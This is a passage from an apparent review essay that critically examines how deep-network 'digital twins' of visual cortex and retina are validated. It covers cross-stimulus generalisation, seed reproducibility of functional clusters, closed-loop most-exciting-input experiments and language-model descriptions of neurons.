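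Wang and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on their foundation model of mouse visual cortex. They adapted its shared core to four new mice, with 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons each. They did all the fitting on natural films, then tested the models on still photographs, drifting striped patches called Gabor filters, flashing dots, drifting noise patterns and fields of moving dots.

For every type of stimulus, these models predicted the neurons better than models fitted from scratch to each mouse. With the drifting patches, 16 minutes of film were enough for the median neuron's score to pass 0.55 after division by the noise ceiling, while models fitted from scratch needed more than an hour. This is good evidence that the core learned something general about mouse vision, but a score of 0.55 corresponds to only about 30% of the explainable variance.

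A more direct test for functional claims is whether the model correctly predicts a neuron's preferences. The team measured the preferred orientation of about 30,000 neurons in three mice, once from recordings and once from the model's predictions. Among the 43% of neurons that the model predicted to be at least moderately selective for orientation, the two measurements differed by a median of 7 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for random guesses. Among the most selective 11%, the median difference was 4 degrees.

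Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can measure such preferences on a validated model and save recording time for other things. That seems fair for strongly selective neurons and simple patterns. The result is less helpful for the other 57% of neurons, whose preferred orientation is harder to define. It also may not hold for pictures unlike any the team tested, such as an eye without its highlight.

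When a model predicts a neuron's responses to films well but fails on gratings, a researcher can still use it to study responses to films. But the researcher has to drop any general claim that the neuron "prefers vertical edges", because the model failed on the stimuli that would test that claim. Some models of the retina fail in this way on stimuli they were not fitted to.

### Checking the model against anatomy

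The MICrONS project allows another kind of test because it provides both recordings and electron microscopy from the same mouse. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the recordings without any anatomical data. The fitted readout describes each neuron by a position in the visual field and 512 weights, one for each feature in the core.

The positions reproduced the known map of the visual field across the cortex, including its reversal at the border of V1. To test the weights, the team trained a simple classifier to predict anatomical labels from them. The classifier was 68% accurate at predicting which of four visual areas a neuron was in, where chance is 25%. It was 32% accurate at predicting which of 11 excitatory cell types a neuron was, where chance is 9%. Anatomists had defined these types by shape.

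The classifier might have identified cell types from the quality of the recording rather than anything about function, because the types lie at different depths and two-photon images get noisier with depth. The team therefore compared a classifier given only depth with one given both depth and weights. The second did significantly better (*P* < 10⁻⁹), so the weights contain some information about cell type beyond depth, though a *P* value that small doesn't mean they contain much.

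Other studies have used the same model to investigate wiring. Bai describes the finding that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to the same kind of stimulus than if they respond to the same part of the visual field. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that within the upper layers of V1, neurons tolerate more variation in the stimulus than the neurons that send them signals. In both cases the wiring comes from microscopy but the description of function comes from the model, so the findings can be no more reliable than the model's predictions.

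If the classifier had done no better than chance, there would have been little reason to use the weights to study how function relates to structure. Its success shows that the weights correlate with anatomy, but it doesn't show that the core works like the cortex.

### Refitting the model

Fitting a network starts from random parameter values, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. Different seeds can produce equally accurate models with different parameters. Suppose the core contains two identical features. One fit may give a neuron the weights (1, 0) for these features, another (0, 1) and a third (0.5, 0.5), and all three make exactly the same predictions. A researcher who compared the weights would think that the neuron's function had changed.

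The problem is serious for attempts to sort neurons into functional types by grouping those with similar weights. Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues, in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, tested how stable such groups are. They fitted each version of a model three times, with different seeds, to recordings from V1 in seven mice. Then they compared the groups using the adjusted Rand index:

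$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{M - E}$$

*A* is the number of pairs of neurons that share a group in both fits, and *E* is the number expected by chance. *M* is the number of pairs that share a group within one fit, averaged over the two fits. The index is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. This measure is strict. If each fit divides 100 neurons into four groups of 25, then *M* is 1,200 and *E* is about 291. If half of the 1,200 pairs that share a group in the first fit also share one in the second, the index is only (600 − 291)/(1,200 − 291), or 0.34.

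The more accurate models were not more repeatable. The readout that Klindt and colleagues introduced, which has a mask for each neuron's receptive field, gave more consistent groups than a newer readout that takes features from a single point, even though the newer one predicted the neurons better. Removing about half of the core's features did not reduce accuracy, which fits the idea that many were redundant.

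Predicted responses varied less between fits than weights did, but they still differed considerably. With the older readout, estimates from two fits of how strongly a neuron was tuned to orientation differed by roughly half as much as neurons typically differed from the average. With the newer readout, they differed by about 70% as much. A researcher who plans to report a tuning strength from a single fit should therefore check it against several others.

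Fits can agree with each other and still be wrong. Versions of the model with a strong penalty on large weights made predictions that agreed better across seeds, but the penalty had flattened the tuning curves towards each neuron's average response. Only a comparison with recorded responses can reveal an error that all the fits share.

In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) asked whether the groups were unstable because of the models or because V1 has no distinct functional types. They added a term to the fitting procedure that rewards the network for placing neurons in separate clusters. If real types exist, this should make them easier to find.

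The first test of the method used ganglion cells from marmoset retina, which are known to come in distinct types. Groupings from three seeds agreed almost perfectly, with an index of 0.96, and closely matched the types the researchers had assigned separately. The method picked out a group as small as five cells among 145.

In mouse V1, the new term doubled the agreement between seeds. If there were a true number of types, agreement should peak at that number, but the team found no peak when they varied the number of clusters from 5 to 60. Making the term stronger produced plots with clearly separated clusters, but it also made the predictions worse and the groups no more repeatable. The separation came from the fitting procedure, which had removed real differences between neurons.

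Nellen and colleagues conclude that excitatory neurons in mouse V1 probably form a continuum. This is more convincing because the method succeeded in the retina, which shows that it can find types where they exist. Still, V1 might have types that are visible only when researchers combine function with anatomy and genetics, which is how they obtained the finest classification of retinal cells. The finding is also compatible with the anatomical result from MICrONS. If function varies gradually and different cell types tend to occupy different parts of the range, the weights will predict cell type better than chance without forming clusters.

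For now, a claim such as "V1 contains 20 functional types, and type 7 detects corners" would not hold if the model were refitted. A claim about one neuron's preferred stimulus may well hold, because it depends on the model's output and not on the particular weights that produce it.

Refits can vary the recordings and the architecture as well as the seed. Refitting to different recordings shows whether a result depends on a particular session. Some neurons in the MICrONS mouse appeared in more than one session, and Wang and colleagues found that the weights for the same neuron in two sessions were more similar than the weights for different neurons that were close together. Changing the architecture is a harder test because it can expose assumptions shared by every refit of the same architecture.

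### Inspecting the model's internal activity

Accuracy is a weak guide to which parts of a model matter. When Wang and colleagues removed the part that corrects for eye position, accuracy fell by 2.3%. Changing the formula that measures prediction error during fitting, a purely technical choice, made a difference of 9.6%. Claims about internal processing therefore require examining that processing directly.

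Lima and colleagues compared eight models that differed only in their image network. All eight received the same five-frame clips from recordings of three mice running freely in an arena. The image network turned each frame into 108 numbers, a recurrent layer combined the five frames, and a separate readout for each mouse predicted that mouse's neural activity in the next 48 milliseconds. The team fitted each model with three seeds and then froze it.

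In the orientation test, a linear classifier received only the 108 numbers and trained on up to 20,000 gratings. The test gratings had different contrast, blur, noise and stripe width, so that the classifier could not rely on those. A second test used the recurrent layer to detect whether a faint target was present, and a third used it to determine which way a field of dots was moving. The table shows four of the eight networks.

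| Image network | Correlation with neurons | Orientation (chance 0.125) | Faint target (chance 0.5) | Motion direction (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |

The first two networks differ greatly on orientation but detect the faint target equally well. RegNet and AlexNet are another pair that predict the neurons about equally well, but RegNet does better on orientation and AlexNet does better on the other two tests.

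Some of the difference in orientation score between the simple network and SqueezeNet could be due to chance. The score's standard deviation across seeds was 0.022 for the simple network and 0.091 for SqueezeNet. The gap of 0.162 between the two networks is nearly twice the larger standard deviation, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only three runs each. The correlations are also not divided by a noise ceiling. This matters little for ranking models on the same neurons, but it leaves unclear how close any of them came to the best possible score.

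Across the eight networks, prediction accuracy correlated with the orientation score at 0.79 and with the target score at 0.88, so a researcher with no other information would do well to pick the better predictor. But eight related networks fitted to one dataset are too few to establish a general rule, and some of them depart widely from the trend.

Orientation is easier to read from the simple network than from SqueezeNet, but this doesn't show that the simple network is more like V1, because the study didn't measure how easily the same gratings can be told apart from the mice's own neurons. The score also depends on the classifier being linear, and SqueezeNet may contain just as much information about orientation in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. The comparison does rule out using one network's internal activity as evidence of how clearly V1 represents orientation.

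For motion, even the best network scored only 0.562, so these models are a poor basis for claims about how V1 computes direction. They also differ from V1 in how activity is spread across the population. Researchers can break the activity into independent patterns and rank them by how much variance each explains. In mouse V1, the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k* for the *k*th pattern. In the networks it generally fell faster, so a few patterns dominated more than they do in the brain. A claim about how many dimensions V1 uses would fail this check if it were based on these networks, however well they predict single neurons.

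### The mapping from model to neurons

A flexible mapping from a task-trained network's units to neurons can hide a poor match. For example, a neuron might fire only when exactly one of two spots lights up, while the model has one unit for each spot. No weighted sum of the two units can reproduce the neuron's responses, so a linear mapping reveals the mismatch. A mapping with a hidden layer can fit the neuron perfectly because it performs the computation that the model lacks. Someone who looked only at the score would wrongly credit the model with that computation.

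If the goal is accurate prediction, Ivanova and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict the mapping, and the features could even be raw pixels. Restrictions become important when someone claims that a particular network represents the world as the brain does.

Keeping the mapping linear is not always enough. A linear classifier can read out orientation from brain scans of V1 by using broad variations across the tissue, which are distinct from the columns of cells that process orientation. A linear mapping can also be too strict when the measurement is nonlinear. The fluorescence of some calcium indicators levels off after a few spikes, so a linear regression on it may favour a model whose features also level off, even if the neuron's firing does not.

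Ivanova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how complex the mapping is alongside how well it predicts. The number of parameters is the easiest measure, but by that count a mapping that uses five of 500 features is as complex as one that uses them all. Another option is to measure how accuracy grows with the amount of fitting data. If accuracy is still rising when all the data have been used, a low score suggests that the mapping needed more data, not that the hypothesis was wrong.

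A linear readout offers little protection in a data-driven twin, because fitting also shapes the core's features to suit the neurons. For a task-trained network, a simple control is to fit the same kind of mapping from raw pixels or from the same network before training. If the score hardly drops, the features learned from the task do not explain the match.

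## Finding out what a neuron responds to

Researchers can also use a digital twin to search for the picture with the highest predicted response from a neuron. They then show that picture to the same neuron and check whether the neuron fires as predicted. This closed-loop test checks the simplest kind of functional claim, about what a neuron responds to.

### Searching for the most exciting input

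Write *x* for a picture, as a list of each pixel's difference from mid-grey, and $\hat r_n(x)$ for the response that the model predicts from neuron *n*. The most exciting input is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, \hat r_n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\| = c, \qquad \|x\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where *c* sets the total contrast. The computer starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the prediction, rescales the picture to the permitted contrast, and repeats. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, took 256 such steps per picture.

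Without a contrast limit, there may be no best picture. In the linear-nonlinear model, the response depends on the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, which doubles when the contrast doubles. If the contrast $\|x\|$ can be at most $c$, the sum is largest when the picture has the same pattern as the weights, so the neuron's most exciting input is a picture of its own filter, $x^* = c\,w/\|w\|$.

A deep network has no single filter, so the search can stop at a picture that is better than similar pictures but not the best overall. Researchers therefore start from several noise patterns and compare the results. They often add further limits, because an unrestricted search can end in fine speckle that raises the network's output but doesn't resemble anything real. For V4, Karantzas and colleagues fixed the mix of coarse and fine detail at the average of 10,000 photographs and varied only how the detail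 lined up. A most exciting input is the best picture within such limits, and different limits can give a different picture.

The alternative is to screen existing pictures. Karantzas and colleagues ran nearly 1.3 million photographs and 200,000 computer-drawn scenes through their twins and sorted them by predicted response. People can usually recognise what is in a screened picture, but the collection may contain nothing close to the input that would excite the neuron most. When *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* screened 41 million patches of photographs for mouse V1, only 0.006% reached 85% of the predicted response to the most exciting input.

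Both methods compare pictures of equal total contrast, but the pictures can still differ in how much contrast falls on the part of the receptive field that matters. A reviewer raised this point about the work by Karantzas and colleagues, who agreed that contrast might explain some of the differences between pictures, especially for the pictures that suppress firing.

### The first closed-loop tests

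Three groups published tests of this kind in 2019. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues used calcium imaging to record thousands of neurons in mouse V1 while the animals viewed natural images. They fitted a convolutional network to the responses, used it to synthesise a most exciting input for each chosen neuron, and later showed these images to the same neurons. The synthesised images evoked stronger responses than control stimuli, including the images that a linear model predicted would work best. Many of the synthesised images contained more complicated shapes than the striped Gabor patch that textbooks gave as the ideal stimulus for a V1 neuron.

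In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from 107 sites in V4 of three monkeys, where each site could pick up more than one neuron. They took a network already trained to recognise objects, fitted a mapping from its units to the sites, and synthesised pictures meant to push a chosen site's activity beyond its normal range. These pictures typically drove the sites about 40% above the highest rate that ordinary photographs had evoked. The team also tried to raise one site's activity while keeping the others' low, which is harder because neighbouring sites respond to the same part of the picture, and they only partly succeeded.

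Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for pictures that make a neuron fire strongly without using a model of the neuron. They used a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. A computer showed a monkey a batch of these pictures while recording from inferotemporal cortex, the stage after V4. It kept the lists whose pictures evoked the most spikes, recombined them with small random changes, and showed the pictures made from the new lists. Over many rounds, the pictures evoked more firing, and some began to resemble animals or people the monkey knew.

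The first two results are stronger evidence for a fitted model than a good score on held-out photographs. A search for the highest prediction tends to find pictures whose response the model overestimates, so a poor model should fail this test badly. The third method avoids that risk because it measures the neuron's response to every picture in the search. But it uses up recording time on a single search and doesn't produce a model that can be used afterwards to try a million other pictures. It is also limited to pictures that the picture-generating network can generate.

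### What a single best picture leaves out

Experimenters can use gratings and bars to plot a tuning curve, but *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) points out that these stimuli rarely include the one that excites a V1 neuron most. A most exciting input identifies that stimulus but doesn't show how the neuron's response changes around it.

Suppose two neurons both respond most strongly to a picture of a vertical edge. One neuron's response halves when the edge tilts by 10 degrees, and the other's halves at 40 degrees. Although both neurons have the same best picture, only the first neuron's firing is very informative about small tilts.

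The peak may also be a ridge. A standard model of a complex cell in V1 is

$$r(x) = (g_1 \cdot x)^2 + (g_2 \cdot x)^2$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are Gabor patches with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Sliding the stripes of a grating lowers one term and raises the other by nearly the same amount, so the response hardly changes. Each run of the search will return stripes at one position, and the result will look just like the most exciting input of a simple cell, which responds only at that position.

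Carefully designed stimulus sets can help show which feature of an image a neuron responds to. For example, a V4 neuron whose most exciting input shows a curved, furry object might respond to the curve or to the fur. Comparing its average responses to shapes and to textures separates the two. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes running V4 twins on stimuli that Kim and colleagues had shown to monkeys, including 225 flat shapes built from convex and concave pieces of outline, and a set of natural textures. Kim and colleagues had found some V4 neurons selective for shape and others selective for texture.

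### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

A designed set can only reveal tolerances that its designer thought of. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a way to find them without guessing. For each neuron, the computer looked for 20 pictures that differed from one another as much as possible while all driving the model neuron hard. In outline, it maximised

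$$\sum_{i<j} \|x_i - x_j\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat r_n(x_i) \ge 0.85\, \hat r_n(x^*) \ \text{ for every } i$$

The method gave the right answer for simulated cells. For simple cells the 20 pictures were nearly identical, and for complex cells the position of the stripes varied from picture to picture.

The team then tested 500 neurons in eight mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,100 photographs. The team fitted the networks and made the pictures overnight, then showed them to the mice on the second day while recording from the same neurons. On average, the varied pictures evoked 75% of the response to the most exciting input, below the 85% that the model had predicted.

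To test whether any picture close enough to the most exciting input would work as well, the team made two kinds of control picture that were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied pictures were. Random alterations of the most exciting input evoked 55% of the response to the varied pictures, and similar-looking patches of photographs evoked 63%. Mice have poor eyesight, so the team also tested whether a neuron's 20 pictures might all look the same to them. A classifier given the activity of the V1 population could tell two of the pictures apart 80% of the time, where chance is 50%.

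For many neurons, the pattern in one part of the receptive field stayed the same across the varied pictures, while the pattern in the other part changed as if seen through a window sliding over a sheet of fabric. The team called this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built new pictures from this rule and showed them to the mice. The table gives the average responses of the living neurons.

| Picture | Response |
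|---|---|
| Texture across the whole receptive field | 31% of the response to the varied pictures |
| Fixed pattern in one part, texture in the other | 86% of the response to the varied pictures |
| Most exciting input with the fixed part blanked out | 74% of the response to the intact picture |
| Most exciting input with the texture part blanked out | 33% of the response to the intact picture |
| Two-part picture with random photograph patches in the fixed part | 55% of the response to the intact picture |
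| Two-part picture with another neuron's texture in the texture part | 74% of the response to the intact picture |

The first two rows are good evidence for the two-part rule, because pictures made from it did nearly as well as pictures made by free search, and the simpler rule of texture everywhere did much worse. The other rows qualify this, because the texture part produces most of the response and a texture chosen for another neuron still works fairly well. The claim that each neuron prefers a particular texture therefore has less support than the claim that the receptive field has two parts.

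The team chose most of these neurons because their pictures varied a lot. They then repeated the test on neurons picked at random from the 79% that were reliable and well predicted, and got similar results. Models fitted to electrode recordings also produced two-part fields, so these fields are unlikely to be an artefact of calcium imaging.

The researchers also suggest that the two parts might help neurons detect the edges of objects. In most neurons the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part did, and the two sides of an object's edge might differ in the same way. The researchers took 11,788 photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and background with gratings. For 99.1% of the model neurons, the best patch contained a piece of outline, compared with 17% of simulated simple cells and 25% of simulated complex cells.

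The responses to these pictures are predictions from a network fitted to neural responses to photographs. No mouse was shown the pictures, and a bird-shaped region filled with stripes looks very different from a photograph. The preference for edges could also follow simply from the receptive field's two-part structure, even if the mouse never uses these cells to find objects. A receptive field whose two halves prefer different scales will respond best to a picture with two scales in it, and in this set only pictures with an outline had two scales.

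### Neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses

A neuron that fires steadily when nothing is on the screen can also respond by firing less. Karantzas and colleagues looked for the pictures that reduce a neuron's firing. They used silicon probes to record 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, with two macaques for each area. After 300 milliseconds of grey screen, a monkey saw 15 pictures in a row for 120 milliseconds each.

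The team fitted twins, which are models that predict neurons' responses, and compared each neuron's predicted responses to the photographs with its resting rate. Neurons with graded responses, which include most of the well-predicted V4 neurons, tended to have a higher resting rate than neurons that respond mainly to a few pictures. The graded neurons' predicted responses fell both above and below their resting rate.

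In the graded group, the pictures with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another about as much as those with the highest. The usual models of V1 don't predict this. A simulated simple cell fires least for its preferred stripes shifted by half a cycle, and a simulated complex cell has no consistent least-preferred picture. For the recorded V1 neurons, the suppressing pictures differed from the exciting ones in orientation, scale and texture, often all at once. The researchers call this dual-feature selectivity and also found it in three visual areas of the mouse.

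The test in living animals used only a small set of photographs that each monkey had seen many times, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4 (the same 75 in colour and in grey). For each neuron, the team looked up the recorded responses to the photographs that the twin ranked highest and lowest in this set. In the group with graded responses, the lowest-ranked photograph usually pushed firing below the resting rate. The twins can therefore identify which of a few dozen ordinary photographs suppress a neuron. The team did not show the monkeys the most suppressing pictures out of a million, or the synthetic ones.

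The researchers also scored the extreme pictures with a second network, which for V4 had a different architecture and was trained only on the neural recordings. The pictures still scored at the extremes, so the result does not depend on a quirk of the first network. But both networks were trained on the same recordings, so they could make the same mistakes.

The paper then argues that each such neuron measures where a picture lies between its two features. To test this, the team scored 200,000 computer-drawn scenes by their similarity to a V4 neuron's most and least exciting pictures, and tried to predict its response from those two scores. The scores accounted for 23% of the variance in the twin's predictions for the graded group and 13% for the other group. When random pictures replaced the extremes, these figures fell to 4% and 2%. Both features clearly matter, but they leave more than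 three-quarters of the variance unexplained, even though the twin's predictions should be easier to account for than real firing.

The timing of the pictures adds some doubt about whether the weakest ones suppress the neurons. The researchers measured the resting rate on a grey screen, but they showed the pictures without gaps, and the models did not account for earlier pictures. If V4 neurons fire less as a sequence goes on, a neuron could fall below its resting rate during a picture that merely fails to excite it. That would not explain why the weakest pictures look alike, but presenting them one at a time would show how much of the drop they cause.

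The reviewers' reports published with *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* were favourable overall, and one called the study "comprehensive and convincing". The other reviewer was more critical, noting that only about half of the V4 neurons met the accuracy threshold, which seemed enough to cast doubt on the V4 results, and that nobody had validated the responses to the large image set. This reviewer also doubted that the new name was much of an advance, since earlier studies had already reported suppression tuned to particular images. The researchers expanded and softened the text in response but added no new analyses, and the reviewer accepted this.

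The objection about the large image set still seems to me the weightiest, because almost everything new in the paper depends on it.

However, the basic observation has independent support. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that neurons in primate visual cortex have both preferred and "anti-preferred" natural images. Karantzas and colleagues note that the two kinds of image seemed unrelated in that study too.

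A picture that strongly excites one V4 neuron also tends to affect many others strongly, raising the firing of some and lowering that of others. This held even when the pictures came from one monkey's neurons and the predictions were for the other monkey's neurons.

### Describing a neuron in words

To turn a set of pictures that excite a neuron into a claim, someone has to say what the pictures have in common. *Letting the neural code speak* uses language models to do this for 205 neurons in V4 and 438 in V1. One model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, writes a long caption for each of a neuron's 15 most exciting photographs, then condenses the captions into a short description. It uses the description to write 15 prompts for new pictures, which the image generator Imagen 4.0 produces. The computer rotates each picture through all angles, shifts it slightly, resizes it by up to 10%, and keeps the version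 with the highest predicted response.

The description passes if the twin predicts a stronger response to the best resulting picture than to 95% of the photographs. For suppression, the procedure starts from the 15 least exciting photographs, and the predicted response to the picture has to fall in the bottom 5%. The researchers tried this only on neurons with graded responses. As a control, they rotated, shifted and resized random photographs in the same way. The table shows the share of neurons that passed at these cutoffs and at a stricter cutoff of 1%.

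| Test | Described, extreme 5% | Random, extreme 5% | Described, extreme 1% | Random, extreme 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The V1 descriptions mention edges, stripe width and contrast. Decades of recordings had already shown that V1 neurons respond to these features, so the match is a useful check on the method. The weak result for suppression in V1 may mean that words are too coarse to describe such features, or that the image generator renders them badly.

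The selection of photographs and the scores for the new pictures both came from the same twin. Suppose the twin responds to shiny highlights and the real neuron does not. The 15 photographs will be full of highlights, the description will mention them, the generator will draw them, and the twin will give the new pictures a high score. The loop tests whether the description captures what the twin responds to, but it can't detect an error in the twin, however many neurons pass.

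The researchers acknowledge this and call experiments in animals an essential next step. They cite *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* as evidence that similar twins have passed closed-loop tests. That is a reason to trust the method in general, but each description still needs its own test. An easier intermediate step would be to grade the pictures with a second, independently built network, as Karantzas and colleagues did.

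Descriptions also lose information that the pictures contain. The team measured how similar each pair of V4 neurons was by their predicted activity and by the features of their exciting pictures. Across pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.52, but at only 0.36 when the team used the short descriptions instead of the pictures. In V1, the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.23, so many V1 neurons with different preferences must have ended up with similar descriptions.

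### The best of many tries

Scoring only the best picture makes the test easier. If each of *k* independent pictures has a chance *q* of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

A random photograph has a 5% chance of beating 95% of photographs. For the best of 20 random photographs, the chance is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If a researcher tried 20 pictures per neuron and kept the best, a 64% success rate would therefore be no evidence for a description. A fair control needs the same number of tries, with the same adjustments to each.

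*Letting the neural code speak* used 15 pictures per neuron. The best of 15 random photographs should pass 54% of the time before any rotation, but the paper's random-photograph control passed only 8.8% of the time. The paper does not report how many photographs the control used, but 8.8% looks like the pass rate for one typical photograph per neuron rather than the best of 15. If so, the gap between 96.1% and 8.8% overstates how much the descriptions contributed.

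The result on the stricter test is harder to explain by the search alone. The best of 15 random photographs should reach the top 1% for about 14% of neurons, far below the 84.4% reported for V4. Rotation and resizing add more tries, but nobody knows how many independent tries they amount to, since versions of one picture resemble each other. If each picture counted as five independent ones, random photographs would pass the 95% test for 98% of neurons and the 99% test for 53%. The search alone could then explain the headline result but not the stricter one.

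Rotation causes a further problem in V1, where a neuron's preferred orientation is often its most important property. A description that gives the wrong orientation can still pass because the computer tries every angle.

A better control would also score each neuron on pictures generated from other neurons' descriptions. Generated pictures tend to have one clear object in the middle, which may excite many V4 neurons whatever the object is. Karantzas and colleagues also found that one neuron's best pictures often have strong effects on others. Pictures generated for other neurons share both of these advantages, which random photographs lack. If a neuron's own description does not score clearly higher than the other neurons' descriptions, it provides little information about that neuron in particular.

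### Near misses

Showing that a description is too narrow requires near misses, which are pictures that keep most of what the description mentions and change one thing. Pictures that fit the description cannot show this, even with a perfect control, just as the eye-like neuron's top photographs could not show whether it responded to eyes or to shiny balls.

The instructions to the language model include a sample answer describing a neuron that responds to any dark object that fills about 20 to 60% of the picture and sits on a pale background. Four changes to the picture would test most of this description.

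| Change to the picture | Prediction from the description | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a black hat with a black beetle of the same size | Little change | The neuron responds to something particular to hats |
| Make the object pale and the background dark | Large drop | The outline matters, and which side is darker does not |
| Cut the dark area into small scattered patches | Large drop | The neuron responds to the amount of dark, not to an object |
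| Enlarge the object to fill 90% of the picture | Clear drop | The stated size range is wrong |

The altered pictures should have the same total contrast as the originals, and the changes should be about equally large when measured pixel by pixel. Otherwise a drop in the neuron's response might only mean that the picture changed a lot. The control pictures in the mouse V1 study show how to do this. Experimenters should also fix the set of pictures in advance and average over it, because picking the best version of each near miss would bring back the search problem.

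The eye-like V4 neuron is an example of why the first kind of change matters. The photographs it responded to most strongly had backgrounds of many colours, but the generated pictures did not reproduce that variety. They still passed the test, so the test did not show whether the neuron ignores the background.

### Equations instead of words

An equation predicts the response to every near miss along the dimension it describes. For a neuron tuned to orientation, one simple form is

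$$r(d) = b + a \cdot 2^{-(|d|/h)^p}$$

where *d* is the angle between the stimulus and the preferred orientation, *b* is the response far from the preferred orientation, *a* is the height of the peak, and *h* is the angle at which the peak has dropped by half. The number *p* sets the shape. With *p* = 2 the curve is the familiar bell, and with *p* = 1 it comes to a sharp point.

Two neurons can have the same preferred orientation and the same *h* of 20 degrees, but one can have a bell-shaped tuning curve and the other a pointed one. At 5 degrees from the peak, the bell-shaped curve is at 96% of its peak height and the pointed curve is at 84%. At 40 degrees, the figures are 6% and 25%. Both neurons would have the same most exciting input and probably the same verbal description, but an afternoon of recording with gratings could tell them apart.

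Scientists normally choose the form of such an equation by hand. Tilbury, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, instead used a system built on a language model to discover equations for orientation tuning. An equation is useful because it makes numerical predictions that anyone can check on new neurons without using the language model.

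An automated discovery system that tries thousands of formulas will find some that fit the noise in a particular recording, so researchers should test the winning formula on neurons and trials that the search didn't use. They should also compare it with the best formula that the same search finds in data with the orientation labels shuffled.

Equations work well for describing how neurons respond to orientation because everyone agrees that the input should be the stimulus's angle. For a V4 neuron that responds to something like an eye, nobody yet knows which few measurements of a picture the equation should use.

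## Working out how a circuit computes: a case from the retina

A most exciting input or a tuning curve describes what a neuron responds to, but not how the cells that feed it produce the response. A researcher can form a hypothesis about how they do so by following the signal through every unit of a fitted model to the output. One such hypothesis, about an odd response in the retina, was tested on living tissue, and the results went against part of it.

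The retina is well suited to working out how a circuit computes. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, points out that it has clearly defined inputs and outputs, that it keeps working in a dish, and that an experimenter can stimulate its entire input layer by shining patterned light on it. Anatomists also know the rules by which its cells connect. Bipolar cells excite ganglion cells and amacrine cells, and amacrine cells, with few exceptions, inhibit the cells they contact. Experimenters can therefore use a drug that blocks inhibition to distinguish explanations that require amacrine cells from those that rely on bipolar cells alone.

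### A network with three layers

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, recorded from ganglion cells in salamander retinas while showing the retinas photographs for about 50 minutes. Each photograph jittered to imitate tiny eye movements, and every second the picture jumped to a new scene or a new part of the same one. The team also showed the retinas white noise, a flickering random checkerboard, and fitted separate networks to the two sets of responses. Their results come from 26 cells that responded reliably across three recordings. All but one belonged to types that the team classed as OFF, though most of these also respond to brightening.

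The network has three layers because signals in the retina pass strong thresholds at three points: the output of bipolar cells, the output of amacrine cells, and spike generation in ganglion cells. The first two layers each contain eight types of unit, and every type repeats across the visual field. A first-layer unit filters a patch of 15 by 15 squares over the last 400 milliseconds. A second-layer unit combines first-layer units from 11 by 11 positions, and each model ganglion cell adds up the whole second layer. Only the first layer combines signals from different moments.

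The team chose eight types because fewer made the predictions worse and more hardly improved them. The retina has more than 50 types of interneuron, and eight was not meant as an estimate of that number. With eight types, the network's predictions came close to the noise ceiling, but the team estimated that ceiling from only five to ten repeats and expected more repeats to raise it.

### Comparing model units with recorded interneurons

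The researchers fitted the network only to ganglion cells, so its internal units did not have to behave like the retina's interneurons. To test whether they did, the researchers used recordings from inside 43 interneurons in other retinas (26 amacrine cells, 7 bipolar cells and 10 that could have been either) responding to a white-noise checkerboard. They ran the same checkerboard through the network and correlated each cell's voltage with the activity of the model units before the threshold.

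For each interneuron they searched all 16 types of unit at every position and kept the strongest correlation. The two layers have 36 by 36 and 26 by 26 positions, which makes

$$8 \times 36^2 + 8 \times 26^2 = 15{,}776$$

candidates. The best of so many could look good by luck. The danger is smaller than the number suggests, because the squares of a white-noise checkerboard flicker independently, so a unit looking at the wrong place has little in common with the cell. The strong correlations did cluster around one place, as they should if the match is real.

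As a control, the team compared the interneurons with one another. Two cells of the same type in different retinas never respond identically, so their similarity sets a realistic upper limit on how closely a model unit could match a cell. The cells had been at different positions relative to the checkerboard, so the team first fitted a small model to each cell so that they could compare all the cells as if they had been at the same spot. They then found each cell's best match among the others. These matches were about as close as those between cells and model units.

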